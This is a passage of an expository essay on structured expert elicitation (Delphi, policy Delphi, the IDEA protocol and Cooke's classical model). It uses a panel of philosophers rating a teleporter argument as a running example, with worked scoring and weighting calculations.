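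The facilitator can send back reasons as well as statistics, which gives judges something to evaluate, but this did not improve accuracy when Dalkey tested it. He asked students whose second answers lay outside the quartiles to explain them, and passed a summary of the explanations to the group. He cautioned that the students were only exchanging opinions, and that hard information might have had a different effect. The experiment is also weak evidence about philosophical objections, which other judges can check against the text, unlike an explanation of how someone guessed the number of telephones in Africa.

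*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) compared two kinds of feedback in a real Delphi study with experts. One group received summary statistics and reasons between rounds, and the other received only reasons. The experts changed their opinions to a similar degree in both groups. But on one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement developed differently, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only reasons. Agreement also fell among the ten philosophers when four of them accepted the objection. The result suggests that some of the agreement in an ordinary Delphi comes from the statistics. It doesn't show that the experts who saw only reasons became more accurate, since their ratings had no answer key.

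In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir simulated how far that could go. They gave imaginary experts random first-round ratings from 1 to 10, so the experts had nothing to learn from each other. Between rounds, each expert's rating moved towards the average of the nearest cluster of ratings. A conformity setting between 0 and 1 determined how far. At 0.5, a rating of 3 would move to 4 if the cluster averaged 5.

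Raising the conformity setting from 0 to 1 considerably shifted most of the standard measures of consensus. The share of pairs of experts in exact agreement changed by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fleiss' kappa, a measure intended to discount agreement that arises by chance, changed by 0.50. The distance between the quartiles was much less sensitive to conformity, but it depended more than any other measure on the number of experts. Conformity is built into the simulation, so the results can't show how much real experts conform, but they do show that a panel with no information can finish a Delphi with a high consensus score.

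Asking judges why they changed their answers is one way to tell the cases apart. In health research, *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* (2020) reports that participants in Delphi surveys often credited having time to reflect, or said that seeing others' scores encouraged them to think about the question from another person's position. Such accounts are useful but not decisive, because people may not recognise their own conformity, and Dalkey's students did not become more accurate through reflection alone. A philosophy panel can ask for more specific reasons. A judge who lowers her rating from 70 to 35 should identify the premise she no longer accepts and say what is wrong with it. If her only reason is that others rated the argument lower, the organiser has learned nothing new about it.

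### Lost dissenters and the facilitator's summary

Agreement can also rise because people leave. If the philosophers who gave 20 and 25 don't return the second questionnaire, the panel's mean goes from 61 to about 71 and its lowest rating becomes 60, although nobody has changed their mind. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, says that experts are more likely to drop out as the number of rounds increases. In Meijering and Tobi's experiment, more experts dropped out when the feedback included statistics. People may lose interest once they see that they are outnumbered, but a drop-out rate doesn't show whether the dissenters were the ones who left.

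An organiser who has sealed first answers can compare the first ratings of judges who stayed with those of judges who left. She can also calculate the final result with and without the last answers of the judges who left. If the two results differ much, the panel's consensus depends partly on who stayed.

The facilitator also influences the judges, though less visibly. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes a conventional Delphi in which a small team designs the questionnaire, summarises the answers and writes a new questionnaire based on the summary. This team therefore decides what the judges think about and what they learn of each other's views, and it can mislead them without intending to. For example, the conventional summary of the ten ratings, with a median of 67.5 and quartiles of 60 and 75, does not show that any rating was as low as 20. A judge who gave 70 would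 reasonably conclude that the panel broadly agrees with her.

The facilitator has even more discretion when summarizing reasons. "Two judges questioned the use of 'survive'" and "The conclusion does not follow, because 'survive' means something different in the second premise" are both fair summaries of the same objection, but only the second is likely to make readers recheck the text. For a panel of ten, the simplest precaution is to circulate every rating and every reason in full, in random order. If that is too much material, each judge can approve the summary of her own reasons before the others see it. If an AI system wrote the summary, its choices would influence every judge.

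### When judges recognise each other

Sharing full texts can also reveal who wrote them, even though Delphi hides names. Perhaps a few hundred philosophers write regularly about personal identity. If one of them objects that survival is not what matters, using her favourite example and her usual turn of phrase, other panellists will probably recognise her. Any former students of hers on the panel may then feel pressure to agree with her, which anonymity is meant to prevent. The facilitator can paraphrase her answer to hide her identity, but this loses her exact wording, and in philosophy the objection may depend on it.

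Anonymous answers still reveal the writer's tone. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and found that some pressures towards consensus remain despite the procedure. For example, judges may treat another panellist's confidence as a sign of expertise when it actually signals status.

Total anonymity also has drawbacks. Khodyakov notes that panellists often want to know something about the others to put their answers in context. RAND's online system, ExpertLens, typically shows them a participant's role, such as clinician or researcher, but not the person's name. On a panel of ten philosophers, the description "specialist in Buddhist accounts of the self" would probably identify one person. An organiser could lower the risk by recruiting from several subfields and countries, so that fewer judges know each other's work, and could ask everyone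 afterwards whose answers they think they recognised. The facilitator always knows who the judges are, so a senior figure in their field is a bad choice for the job.

### Is the panel estimating anything?

All of Dalkey's experiments used questions with known answers. But organisations were already using Delphi for value judgments, such as how to weight a company's objectives, and he devoted a section of the memo to whether this made sense. He saw a paradox in people's attitudes to such judgments. Most people thought value judgments could not be true or accurate, yet policymakers who had drawn up a list of objectives for their company seemed to assume there was something to get right, since they would hardly accept that any other list was just as good.

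Dalkey proposed to treat that assumption as a hypothesis with three testable consequences:

- Individual answers should not be capricious. People ought to give fairly stable answers, but asking them twice is a poor test because they remember what they said. He therefore suggested looking at the distribution of the group's answers, which should not be flat or U-shaped.
- Answers should converge under feedback, since people who are trying to estimate the same thing should treat each other's answers as information.
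- Two very similar groups should reach similar judgments, and should move in the same direction when they revise.

Dalkey thought that if most judgments in some area failed these tests, those judgments would have little substance. The proposal is attractive for philosophy because none of the tests requires knowing the correct answers.

Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, tested Delphi on value judgments. Two groups of students in Los Angeles listed and rated the values they considered important to higher education and to the quality of life. The ratings generally formed a rough bell curve with a single peak. Correlations between the groups were high, and the ratings converged about as much as answers to factual questions do. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits value judgments as well as factual ones.

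The students passed the tests, but a panel with a shared bias could pass them too. If philosophers tend to overrate fluent arguments, their ratings of the teleporter argument will cluster around a single peak that is too high, and feedback will draw them closer to it. A second panel with similar training will converge on the same inflated rating. The table applies the tests to this case and three others.

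| What lies behind the answers | Single peak at first? | Convergence under feedback? | Do similar panels agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge that the judges share | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bias that the judges share | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random answers from judges who conform | No | Yes | Not across many questions |
| Two opposed schools, one of which is right | No | Mostly within each school | Yes, if the schools have the same proportions |

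Convergence is the weakest of the tests, since even random numbers passed it in Birko and colleagues' simulation. The other two can detect noise. If two panels' ratings of 30 arguments were uncorrelated, for example, an organiser would have good reason to ignore both panels. With only one argument, though, two panels of guessers could both give ratings near the middle of the scale by chance.

A panel can also fail to meet Dalkey's standard when the question has a correct answer. Philosophers who think survival requires a continuing body and philosophers who think psychological continuity is enough might produce a U-shaped distribution. By that standard, the split would count against the existence of a correct answer, but it could just as well mean that one school is correct. Dalkey also mentions evidence that people converge very little when reporting personal feelings about a question. Judges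 might therefore fail the convergence test just because they took a request to assess an argument as a request for their intuitions.

Dalkey asked for "highly similar groups", but similar groups are the most likely to share a bias. The high correlations of 1971 came from students at a single university, who may have agreed about the quality of life because their own lives were similar. Agreement between panels with different training would be better evidence, though those panels could still share a bias that comes from the text they all read. To test for this, an organiser could give one panel the AI's original prose and a matched panel the same argument as a list of numbered premises. If the first panel's ratings were much higher, the prose would be the likely reason.

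### Policy Delphi

A Delphi study can explore disagreement instead of seeking consensus. Murray Turoff designed the policy Delphi, which he describes in a chapter of the book he edited with Harold Linstone, to bring out the range of positions on an issue and the best case for each. The facilitator still collects anonymous answers and returns them over several rounds, but uses the later rounds to find out why participants disagree. Birko and colleagues describe a wider move in this direction among researchers who worry that the usual procedure creates artificial agreement and hides views that deserve attention.

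A policy Delphi fits conceptual questions well. In the teleporter case, the judges could report their disagreement instead of settling on a number between 20 and 80. Eight of them might find the argument strong, and two might think it equivocates on "survive". After reading the objection, four of the eight might agree with it, while the other four offer a reading on which the word keeps one meaning throughout. Someone deciding whether to rely on the argument would learn more from this than from a median of 35, and could check whether the proposed reading works. They would still have to make the decision themselves, because a policy Delphi has no rule for turning the judges' positions into a verdict.

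## The IDEA protocol: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

Unlike a policy Delphi, the IDEA protocol lets judges argue with each other directly and uses a formula to produce a final verdict. It takes most of its parts from other methods: private rounds from Delphi, conversation from ordinary meetings, and a mathematical result from methods such as Cooke's. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) recommends it mainly to conservation researchers, who rarely have the money for elaborate procedures, but also lists uses in biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting.

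### From private estimates to a group result

If the ten philosophers used IDEA, each would first read the teleporter argument alone, look up whatever she found useful, and submit a private estimate with her reasons. The facilitator would then send everyone a chart of all ten estimates without names, the group's average, and the written comments. The philosophers would discuss their differences in person, on a call or online. Each would then make a second estimate in private, and the organiser would combine the second estimates with a formula. IDEA doesn't specify which formula to use, so the organiser should choose one before seeing any answers.

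During the discussion, the facilitator asks people with unusually high or low estimates to explain them, encourages the group to consider evidence against its views, and looks for places where judges have read the question differently. The group isn't meant to reach agreement. A philosopher who gave the argument 20 could point to the sentence where "survive" changes its meaning. A colleague could propose a reading that avoids the problem and immediately hear what is wrong with it. In a Delphi, that exchange would take at least two more questionnaires. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) mentions a Delphi study that had long delays, possibly because the experts couldn't talk to each other or to the facilitator.

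Direct discussion reduces anonymity somewhat, because a judge who defends a low rating aloud more or less reveals what she wrote. Hanea and colleagues accept this and rely on the private second estimate to limit the harm, since a judge who agreed aloud to be polite can still write down what she thinks. But privacy does not help if a confident colleague has persuaded her of something false.

### Asking for a range as well as a number

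For quantities, IDEA uses four questions. What is the lowest plausible value? What is the highest? What is your best estimate? How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values? Asking for the limits first makes judges less likely to settle on one number and build a narrow range around it.

Judges choose their own confidence level. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite earlier research in which this reduced overconfidence. But one judge's 60% range is not comparable with another's 95% range, so the facilitator rescales them all to 80%. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best estimate and C the stated confidence, then

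lower limit = B − (B − L)(80/C)

upper limit = B + (U − B)(80/C).

Suppose a judge estimates what share of specialists in personal identity would agree that the argument equivocates. Her best estimate is 0.60, and she is 60% confident that the true share lies between 0.50 and 0.75. Rescaling this range to 80% confidence multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower limit becomes 0.60 − 0.10 × 1.33, or about 0.47, and the upper limit becomes 0.60 + 0.15 × 1.33, or about 0.80. If she had been more than 80% confident, rescaling would have narrowed the range.

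The formula assumes that a range widens in proportion to the judge's confidence in it. If the judge's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of her best estimate, the factor would be about 1.52, and her range would run from 0.45 to 0.83. The formula can also give impossible values, such as a share above 1, which the facilitator replaces with the nearest possible value. Hemming and colleagues found that more elaborate methods made little difference to the charts or the discussions. They show judges the rescaled ranges and ask them to correct any that don't match their beliefs.

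When the question asks for the probability of a single event, IDEA drops the confidence question and keeps the other three. No later observation could show that the true probability of the teleporter's passenger surviving lay between 0.5 and 0.7, because the passenger either survives or doesn't. A survey, by contrast, could show whether 0.60 was the right share of specialists. Hanea and colleagues concede that the limits lack a precise meaning for single events. They ask for the limits mainly to make judges think harder about the best estimate, and to get a rough idea of how unsure each judge is.

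In their reef study, Hemming and colleagues averaged the experts' best estimates, lower limits and upper limits separately. If one philosopher puts the probability of death between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0.8 and 0.9, this method gives 0.45 to 0.55, a narrow range that both of them reject. Hemming warns in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* that averaged ranges tend to be overconfident. A panel can at least show readers the split by publishing the individual ranges next to the average. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared many formulas on several data sets and found that most performed very similarly, though one stood out as the best and another as the worst. Organisers can also weight judges by past performance, as in Cooke's classical model.

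### Forecasting world events

IDEA's developers refined and tested it in a forecasting tournament started in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. One question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that the protocol did well compared with an equal-weight average and with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. Some of their results were not statistically significant, and they say the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

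*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* covers all four years of the tournament, with 150 participants and 155 questions. Most participants were more accurate after discussion than before it. Those who posted more comments and shared or read more sources made better forecasts, but conscientious people may both post more and forecast better, so this doesn't prove that the discussion helped them.

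Participants also became more confident after discussion, giving narrower ranges. But there was little sign that more confident participants were more accurate, and active participants were no more confident than the rest. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that confidence rose because people saw each other's ranges, not because of the arguments. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment also became more confident after seeing other people's numbers. A philosophy panel should be careful about treating narrower second-round ranges as evidence that the discussion resolved anything.

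### How much comes from averaging?

A group's combined estimate can be more accurate than its typical member's even without discussion, because individual errors partly cancel. The Great Barrier Reef study lets us compare this gain with the gain from the second round. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 participants to predict 14 quantities, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C, and randomly assigned them to eight groups of nine or ten. Fifty-eight people completed both rounds. The researchers could score only 13 of the quantities, because the method of recording stranded turtles changed during the study.

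On an error score where 0 is perfect, the median participant scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group average scored 0.032. Averaging alone reduced the error by about a quarter, before participants had seen each other's answers. After feedback and discussion, the median group scored 0.027, a smaller gain. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, without becoming wider. Combining all 58 participants' answers was no more accurate than combining those of a typical group of five to nine, as one would expect if participants' errors were correlated.

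Some of the second-round gain came from correcting mistakes. One participant had predicted that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey of a reef, then realised the error and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of nine, this correction alone would lower the average by 6.6. Using the median would have reduced the effect of this error without any discussion, but it can't fix answers to a question that people have understood in different ways. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, and the facilitator clarified both before the second round.

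When participants changed a best estimate, they typically moved closer to the truth about 67% of the time, but a change in a group's average brought it closer only about 52% of the time. Individuals can improve while the average gets worse, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the truth is 50, and four judges say 40 and a fifth says 90, their average is exactly right. If the fifth judge then lowers her estimate to 60, her own answer is much better, but the average drops to 44. Studies that report only how much individuals improved can therefore exaggerate what a panel gains from discussion.

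The reef study also provides little evidence about live conversation, because participants sent their comments to the facilitator, who circulated them by email once a day for ten days. The procedure was close to a Delphi with very frequent feedback.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Assessing published research, as groups do in the repliCATS project, is closer to judging an argument. The project also used face-to-face discussion. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, worked in five groups of five to judge 25 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. For each claim, they estimated the probability that a repeat of the study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Other researchers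 had already run the repeat studies, but neither the participants nor the facilitators were told the results.

Participants had about 15 minutes to read about each claim and record a private estimate with reasons, then about 15 minutes to discuss it. Their average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Prediction markets on the projects that supplied the claims had been right 71% to 86% of the time. Some participants may have already known an outcome, although the facilitators asked anyone who did to stay out of the discussion. The 84% can't be attributed to discussion, because there is no accuracy figure for each round.

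In the second round, after discussion, 254 of 625 individual estimates became more accurate, 121 became less accurate and 250 stayed the same. The average Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't), fell by 0.03. For comparison, participants' average scores in the first round ranged from about 0.13 for the best to about 0.25 for the worst.

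Judges could have produced a drop that large just by moving towards each other, as Lorenz and colleagues' identity implies. For example, if two judges give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 to a claim that replicates, and both then change to 0.6, their average squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

But convergence can't explain all of the improvement. The estimates that improved moved 13 percentage points on average, and those that got worse moved 11. Across all 625 estimates, the net movement was about three points towards the correct outcome. If the judges had only moved towards their group's average, each by the same proportion, the net movement would have been zero. So the groups' averages improved slightly.

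The participants who changed their estimates most were also the most accurate in the second round. Dalkey found that holdouts were more accurate than swingers, but he compared their first answers, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Someone who starts out wrong can respond well to criticism and end up more accurate than the holdouts. With only 25 participants, the result is suggestive at best.

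The written comments show why participants changed their estimates. One went from 75 to 40 after learning in the discussion that the study had used an existing data set and several tests. Another went from 70 to 50 after noticing a mismatch between the sample size and the reported statistics, and admitted to having "missed a very important point". A philosopher who overlooked the shift in the meaning of "survive" could correct herself in the same way, by rereading the text. A third participant, however, raised an estimate because others in the group knew more about the field and sounded more confident. Deferring to them may be sensible, but everyone who does so will share their mistakes.

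Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some thought a very large effect made a claim more credible, while others thought it was too large to be true. A facilitator who asks only which features of a paper matter would miss this disagreement. Philosophers can easily disagree in the same way, for example when one admires an argument for relying on a single simple principle and another distrusts it for that reason.

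Participants who gave more kinds of reasons tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was weak, and Wintle and colleagues treat it as exploratory. Counting kinds of reasons would be a poor way to choose philosophers, because a philosopher can list many considerations without finding the one that matters.

Predicting whether a study will replicate also differs from judging the quality of an argument. One participant ignored the group's criticisms of a study's methods because the replication would use the same methods and so would probably get the same result. That is good forecasting, but it doesn't address whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, which a philosophy panel would have to judge.

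None of these three projects had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. Earlier experiments make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Dalkey's students did not improve when they answered again alone, and the people who worked alone in Gürçay and colleagues' study did not improve significantly.

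### From forecasts to peer review

In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022) propose that journals use IDEA to assess submissions. Reviewers would privately answer a fixed set of questions about a paper's quality, giving numerical scores, ranges and written reasons. They would then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them and score the paper again. The editor would receive the combined scores, the remaining disagreements and a record of how well each reviewer's reasons withstood criticism. A journal could reveal the reviewers' names at the end.

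The proposal wouldn't necessarily require more reviewers. Most structured elicitations use three to seven experts, and Marcoci and colleagues cite a survey in which papers received about 3.5 reviews on average. But it would take more of each reviewer's time, and reviewers in different time zones would sometimes have to meet.

They also want editors to look beyond well-known names. The reef study supports this, since neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants recommended men as experts more than twice as often as women, yet the women's 80% ranges contained the truth about 81% of the time and the men's only 61%. The women's ranges were somewhat wider, however. It is hard to say whether reputation is an equally poor guide in philosophy, because nobody can score philosophers' answers in the same way.

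Reviewers may not mean the same thing by a score of 70. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that scores and ranges still make disagreements easier to spot. The benefits they describe come from other settings, and they write that how far these benefits would extend to peer review "is an empirical question that remains unaddressed". The repliCATS results are encouraging but don't settle that question, because editors have to judge a paper's importance and originality as well as whether its findings will hold up.

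### Uses where answers are missing

Organisers already use IDEA on questions whose answers they can't check, at least for now. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Performance Enhancement*, 33 participants from fields including philosophy and military affairs proposed emerging issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers wanted participants to understand technical terms in the same way, but didn't seek agreement on the scores.

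In December 2025, the organisation SaferAI described a more demanding use. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a cyberattack into steps and ask experts how much AI would help with each one. For example, experts estimate how likely it is that a criminal group using an AI system could develop a particular kind of malware, given the hardest task the system can reliably solve. They answer the four IDEA questions for about five levels of AI capability, and skilled forecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

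Because this is so slow, Murray and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a language model. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists and averaged the answers without a discussion. The results closely matched those of one of two human groups, but Murray and colleagues point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong. The five simulated specialists answered separately, but all their answers came from the same model.

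To combine the human estimates, the computer simulation picks one expert at a time and uses all of that expert's answers together, a method that would be useful to philosophers. Suppose an argument needs two premises that are statistically independent. One judge gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, so each judge thinks there is a 9% chance that both premises are true. Averaging each premise separately gives 0.5 and 0.5, which implies a 25% chance, so the panel would appear to find the argument much more plausible than any of its members does.

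### What the second estimate gains and loses

Judges' second estimates, made after discussion, are usually a little more accurate than their first, but they are no longer independent. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that the loss of independence in the tournament data was "relatively modest" and that better group accuracy made up for it. Hanea and colleagues describe the correlations between participants as effectively the same before and after discussion.

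The variance formula for correlated judges gives the increase in correlation that would cancel the benefit of discussion. If ten judges start with an error correlation of 0.3 and discussion reduces each judge's error variance by a fifth, their average becomes more accurate as long as the correlation stays below about 0.40. The tournament's organisers could check whether discussion helped overall because they eventually learned what had happened. A philosophy panel has no such outcomes, so it can't measure the change in either error variance or correlation. Its members may also be more willing to follow a respected colleague when no later event can prove that colleague wrong.

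That makes the first estimates essential. Suppose the ten philosophers finish with ratings between 30 and 40, and all ten say that the argument equivocates on "survive". In the first round, two of them found this flaw, and the other eight accepted it after hearing about it. Someone who saw only the final answers might think that all ten had found it independently. The eight still contributed something useful if they checked the objection against the text. The organiser can take the panel's rating from the second round and use the first to count how many judges found each objection alone.

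As a further check, the organiser could split the panel into two groups of five that discuss the argument separately, with no contact until both have submitted their second estimates. If both groups raised the flaw, at least one person in each must have noticed it without help from the other group. If only one group found it, the organiser could show the objection to the other and ask for a reply. The reef results suggest that small groups lose little accuracy.

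## Cooke's classical model: weighting judges by measured performance

IDEA leaves the choice of formula to the organiser, who usually gives every judge the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to judges who have shown that they can estimate well. Besides the questions the organiser cares about, each judge answers some seed questions, whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Her scores on the seed questions determine her weight on the other questions. Organisers have used the method for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

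Cooke called his method the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing. The hypothesis is that a judge's stated probabilities are accurate, and the organiser measures how well the true answers fit it. One question isn't enough to check a judge's claim that she is 90% sure a quantity lies in some range, but if she gives such ranges for many quantities, about nine in ten should contain the true value.

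### Ranges and seed questions

For each question, a judge gives three numbers, called her 5%, 50% and 95% points. If she is asked what percentage of a country's children are unvaccinated and answers 5, 15 and 25, she means that there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 5, a 50% chance that it is below 15, and a 95% chance that it is below 25.

In the original version, the facilitator interviews each judge alone. Many organisers now hold a workshop first, where judges can clear up ambiguities and practise giving ranges. But Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that judges never see each other's answers and have no chance to revise their own. The model therefore keeps their judgments separate to the end, unlike Delphi and IDEA.

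The best seed questions are predictions in the judges' own subject. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of asking in November about vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December, which nobody can look up yet. If no such predictions are available, organisers can use past figures from unpublished reports, or questions from a neighbouring topic. For example, when a parasite turned up in a new species of oyster, the seed questions were about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

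The resemblance matters because the method assumes that judges who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, cite evidence that performance on almanac questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane mention studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

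Cooke and Goossens say a problem suits expert judgment only if relevant theories and measurements exist, which rules out questions such as "the proclivities of a god". They advise organisers who cannot find seed questions to pursue a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of views in a field. An organiser would therefore need some substitute for seed questions before using the model on the teleporter question.

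### From answers to weights

A judge's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If her probabilities are accurate, the true value should fall in these intervals with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The organiser counts how many of the N true answers fell in each interval and divides by N, which gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The divergence between the observed and expected shares is

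I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they move apart. For an accurate judge, 2N·I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes how far counts stray from their expected values by chance. The judge's calibration score is the probability of straying at least as far as she did:

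calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s, p)).

A score near 0 means an accurate judge would almost never do this badly. The organiser uses the score as a grade and doesn't have to declare the hypothesis true or false.

A judge could earn a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore measures how much her answers narrow things down. The organiser chooses a background range, which for a percentage can simply be 0 to 100. For other quantities it usually stretches from the lowest to the highest value that any judge gave, widened if necessary to include the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this background range that the judge's interval i takes up, then her information score on that question is

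Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

and the organiser averages it over the questions. A judge whose answers spread the probability evenly across the whole background range scores zero.

Each judge's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

or is zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. The organiser scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the judges' probability distributions. For example, suppose one judge has a weight of 0.75 and another 0.25, and they put the chance that more than 20% of children are unvaccinated at 0.2 and 0.6. The panel's probability is then 0.3.

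Cooke and Goossens explain that without the cutoff, judges could sometimes expect more weight for misstating their beliefs. With it, judges get the highest expected weight in the long run by answering honestly. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cutoff, so the organiser tries each judge's calibration score as the cutoff and keeps whichever gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

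### An example with ten seed questions

Suppose two judges each give a low, middle and high estimate of the percentage of unvaccinated children in each of ten countries. Judge A's ranges are wide, typically something like 5, 15 and 25. Judge B is more confident and gives narrower ranges, such as 12, 15 and 18. When the official figures come out, they fall within nine of A's ten ranges but only four of B's.

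| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% point | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% point | 0 | 3 |
| Divergence I(s, p) | 0.075 | 0.751 |
| 2N·I(s, p) | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1.22 | 2.25 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.83 | 0.004 |

For A, the divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.075. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 1.50. A chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least that large 68% of the time, but it reaches B's value of 15.0 less than once in 500 times.

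B's narrower ranges give him almost twice A's information score, but his calibration score is nearly 400 times lower. Without a cutoff he would have about 0.5% of the weight, and with a cutoff of 0.05 he would have none. To match A, he would need an information score of about 460. The highest Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts in studies before 2006 was 3.81. Narrowing his ranges further would also make him miss more of the true values.

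Real panels have members like B. In a Dutch study of office rents, which Cooke and Goossens describe, a risk analyst had the highest information score of the five experts but a calibration score of 0.00006. All the weight went to a portfolio manager with a calibration score of 0.33. A single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 studies in Cooke and Goossens's database. In such cases the panel's answer is one person's answer, and the organiser gives up the benefit of averaging to keep out the bad judges.

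### Do performance weights improve the result?

Weighting judges by performance is tempting because bad judges are common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal, even with equal weights. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of individual experts in the older studies had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with 6.7% of combined distributions. A third of the combined distributions used equal weights.

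Performance weights are worth the extra work only if they beat equal weights. They do so easily on the seed questions used to set them, but a formula fitted to data nearly always does well on the same data, so the weights need to be tested on new questions. Organisers can seldom use the questions they care about, because they turned to experts when nobody could observe the answers. Researchers instead set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

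Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked how well the new combination predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a simplified weighting rule. In his example, two experts put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and ten tosses of a coin give five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the combined probability of heads is 0.5. If we leave out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined probability of heads rises to 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for the missing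 tail. Whichever toss we leave out, the weights shift towards the expert who predicted it worse.

The bias is real, but the example also supports the critics' case. If one coin toss can move an expert's weight from a half to four fifths, the weights are unstable no matter how anyone tests them.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoided the bias by leaving out more questions at once. For each of 33 studies carried out since 2006, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible split (45 for a study with ten seed questions). Performance weights had the better average score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

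The result depends somewhat on using 80% of the questions to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke combined the results for all sizes of split, performance weights did better in 23 studies, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018). The advantage of performance weights also shrank on new questions. On the questions that set the weights, the performance-weighted score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted score, but on the held-out 20% it was only about 1.4 times. In a study labelled San Diego, equal weights did better for every size of split.

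*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), an update covering 49 studies, found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. On held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. The performance-weighted distributions were therefore slightly less well calibrated, but they did better overall because they were much more informative. An organiser who mainly wants to avoid true values falling outside the range has less reason to use performance weights than the result in those 42 studies suggests.

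Performance weights help most when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. In studies where the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, the performance-weighted score was typically 2.1 times the equal-weighted score, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. There is also some evidence that performance weights improve single estimates, although the model isn't designed to do that. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 75 million held-out predictions from the Delft database, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one 74% of the time.

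Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the main validation studies, but the data are public, so sceptics can redo the calculations.

### Skill or luck?

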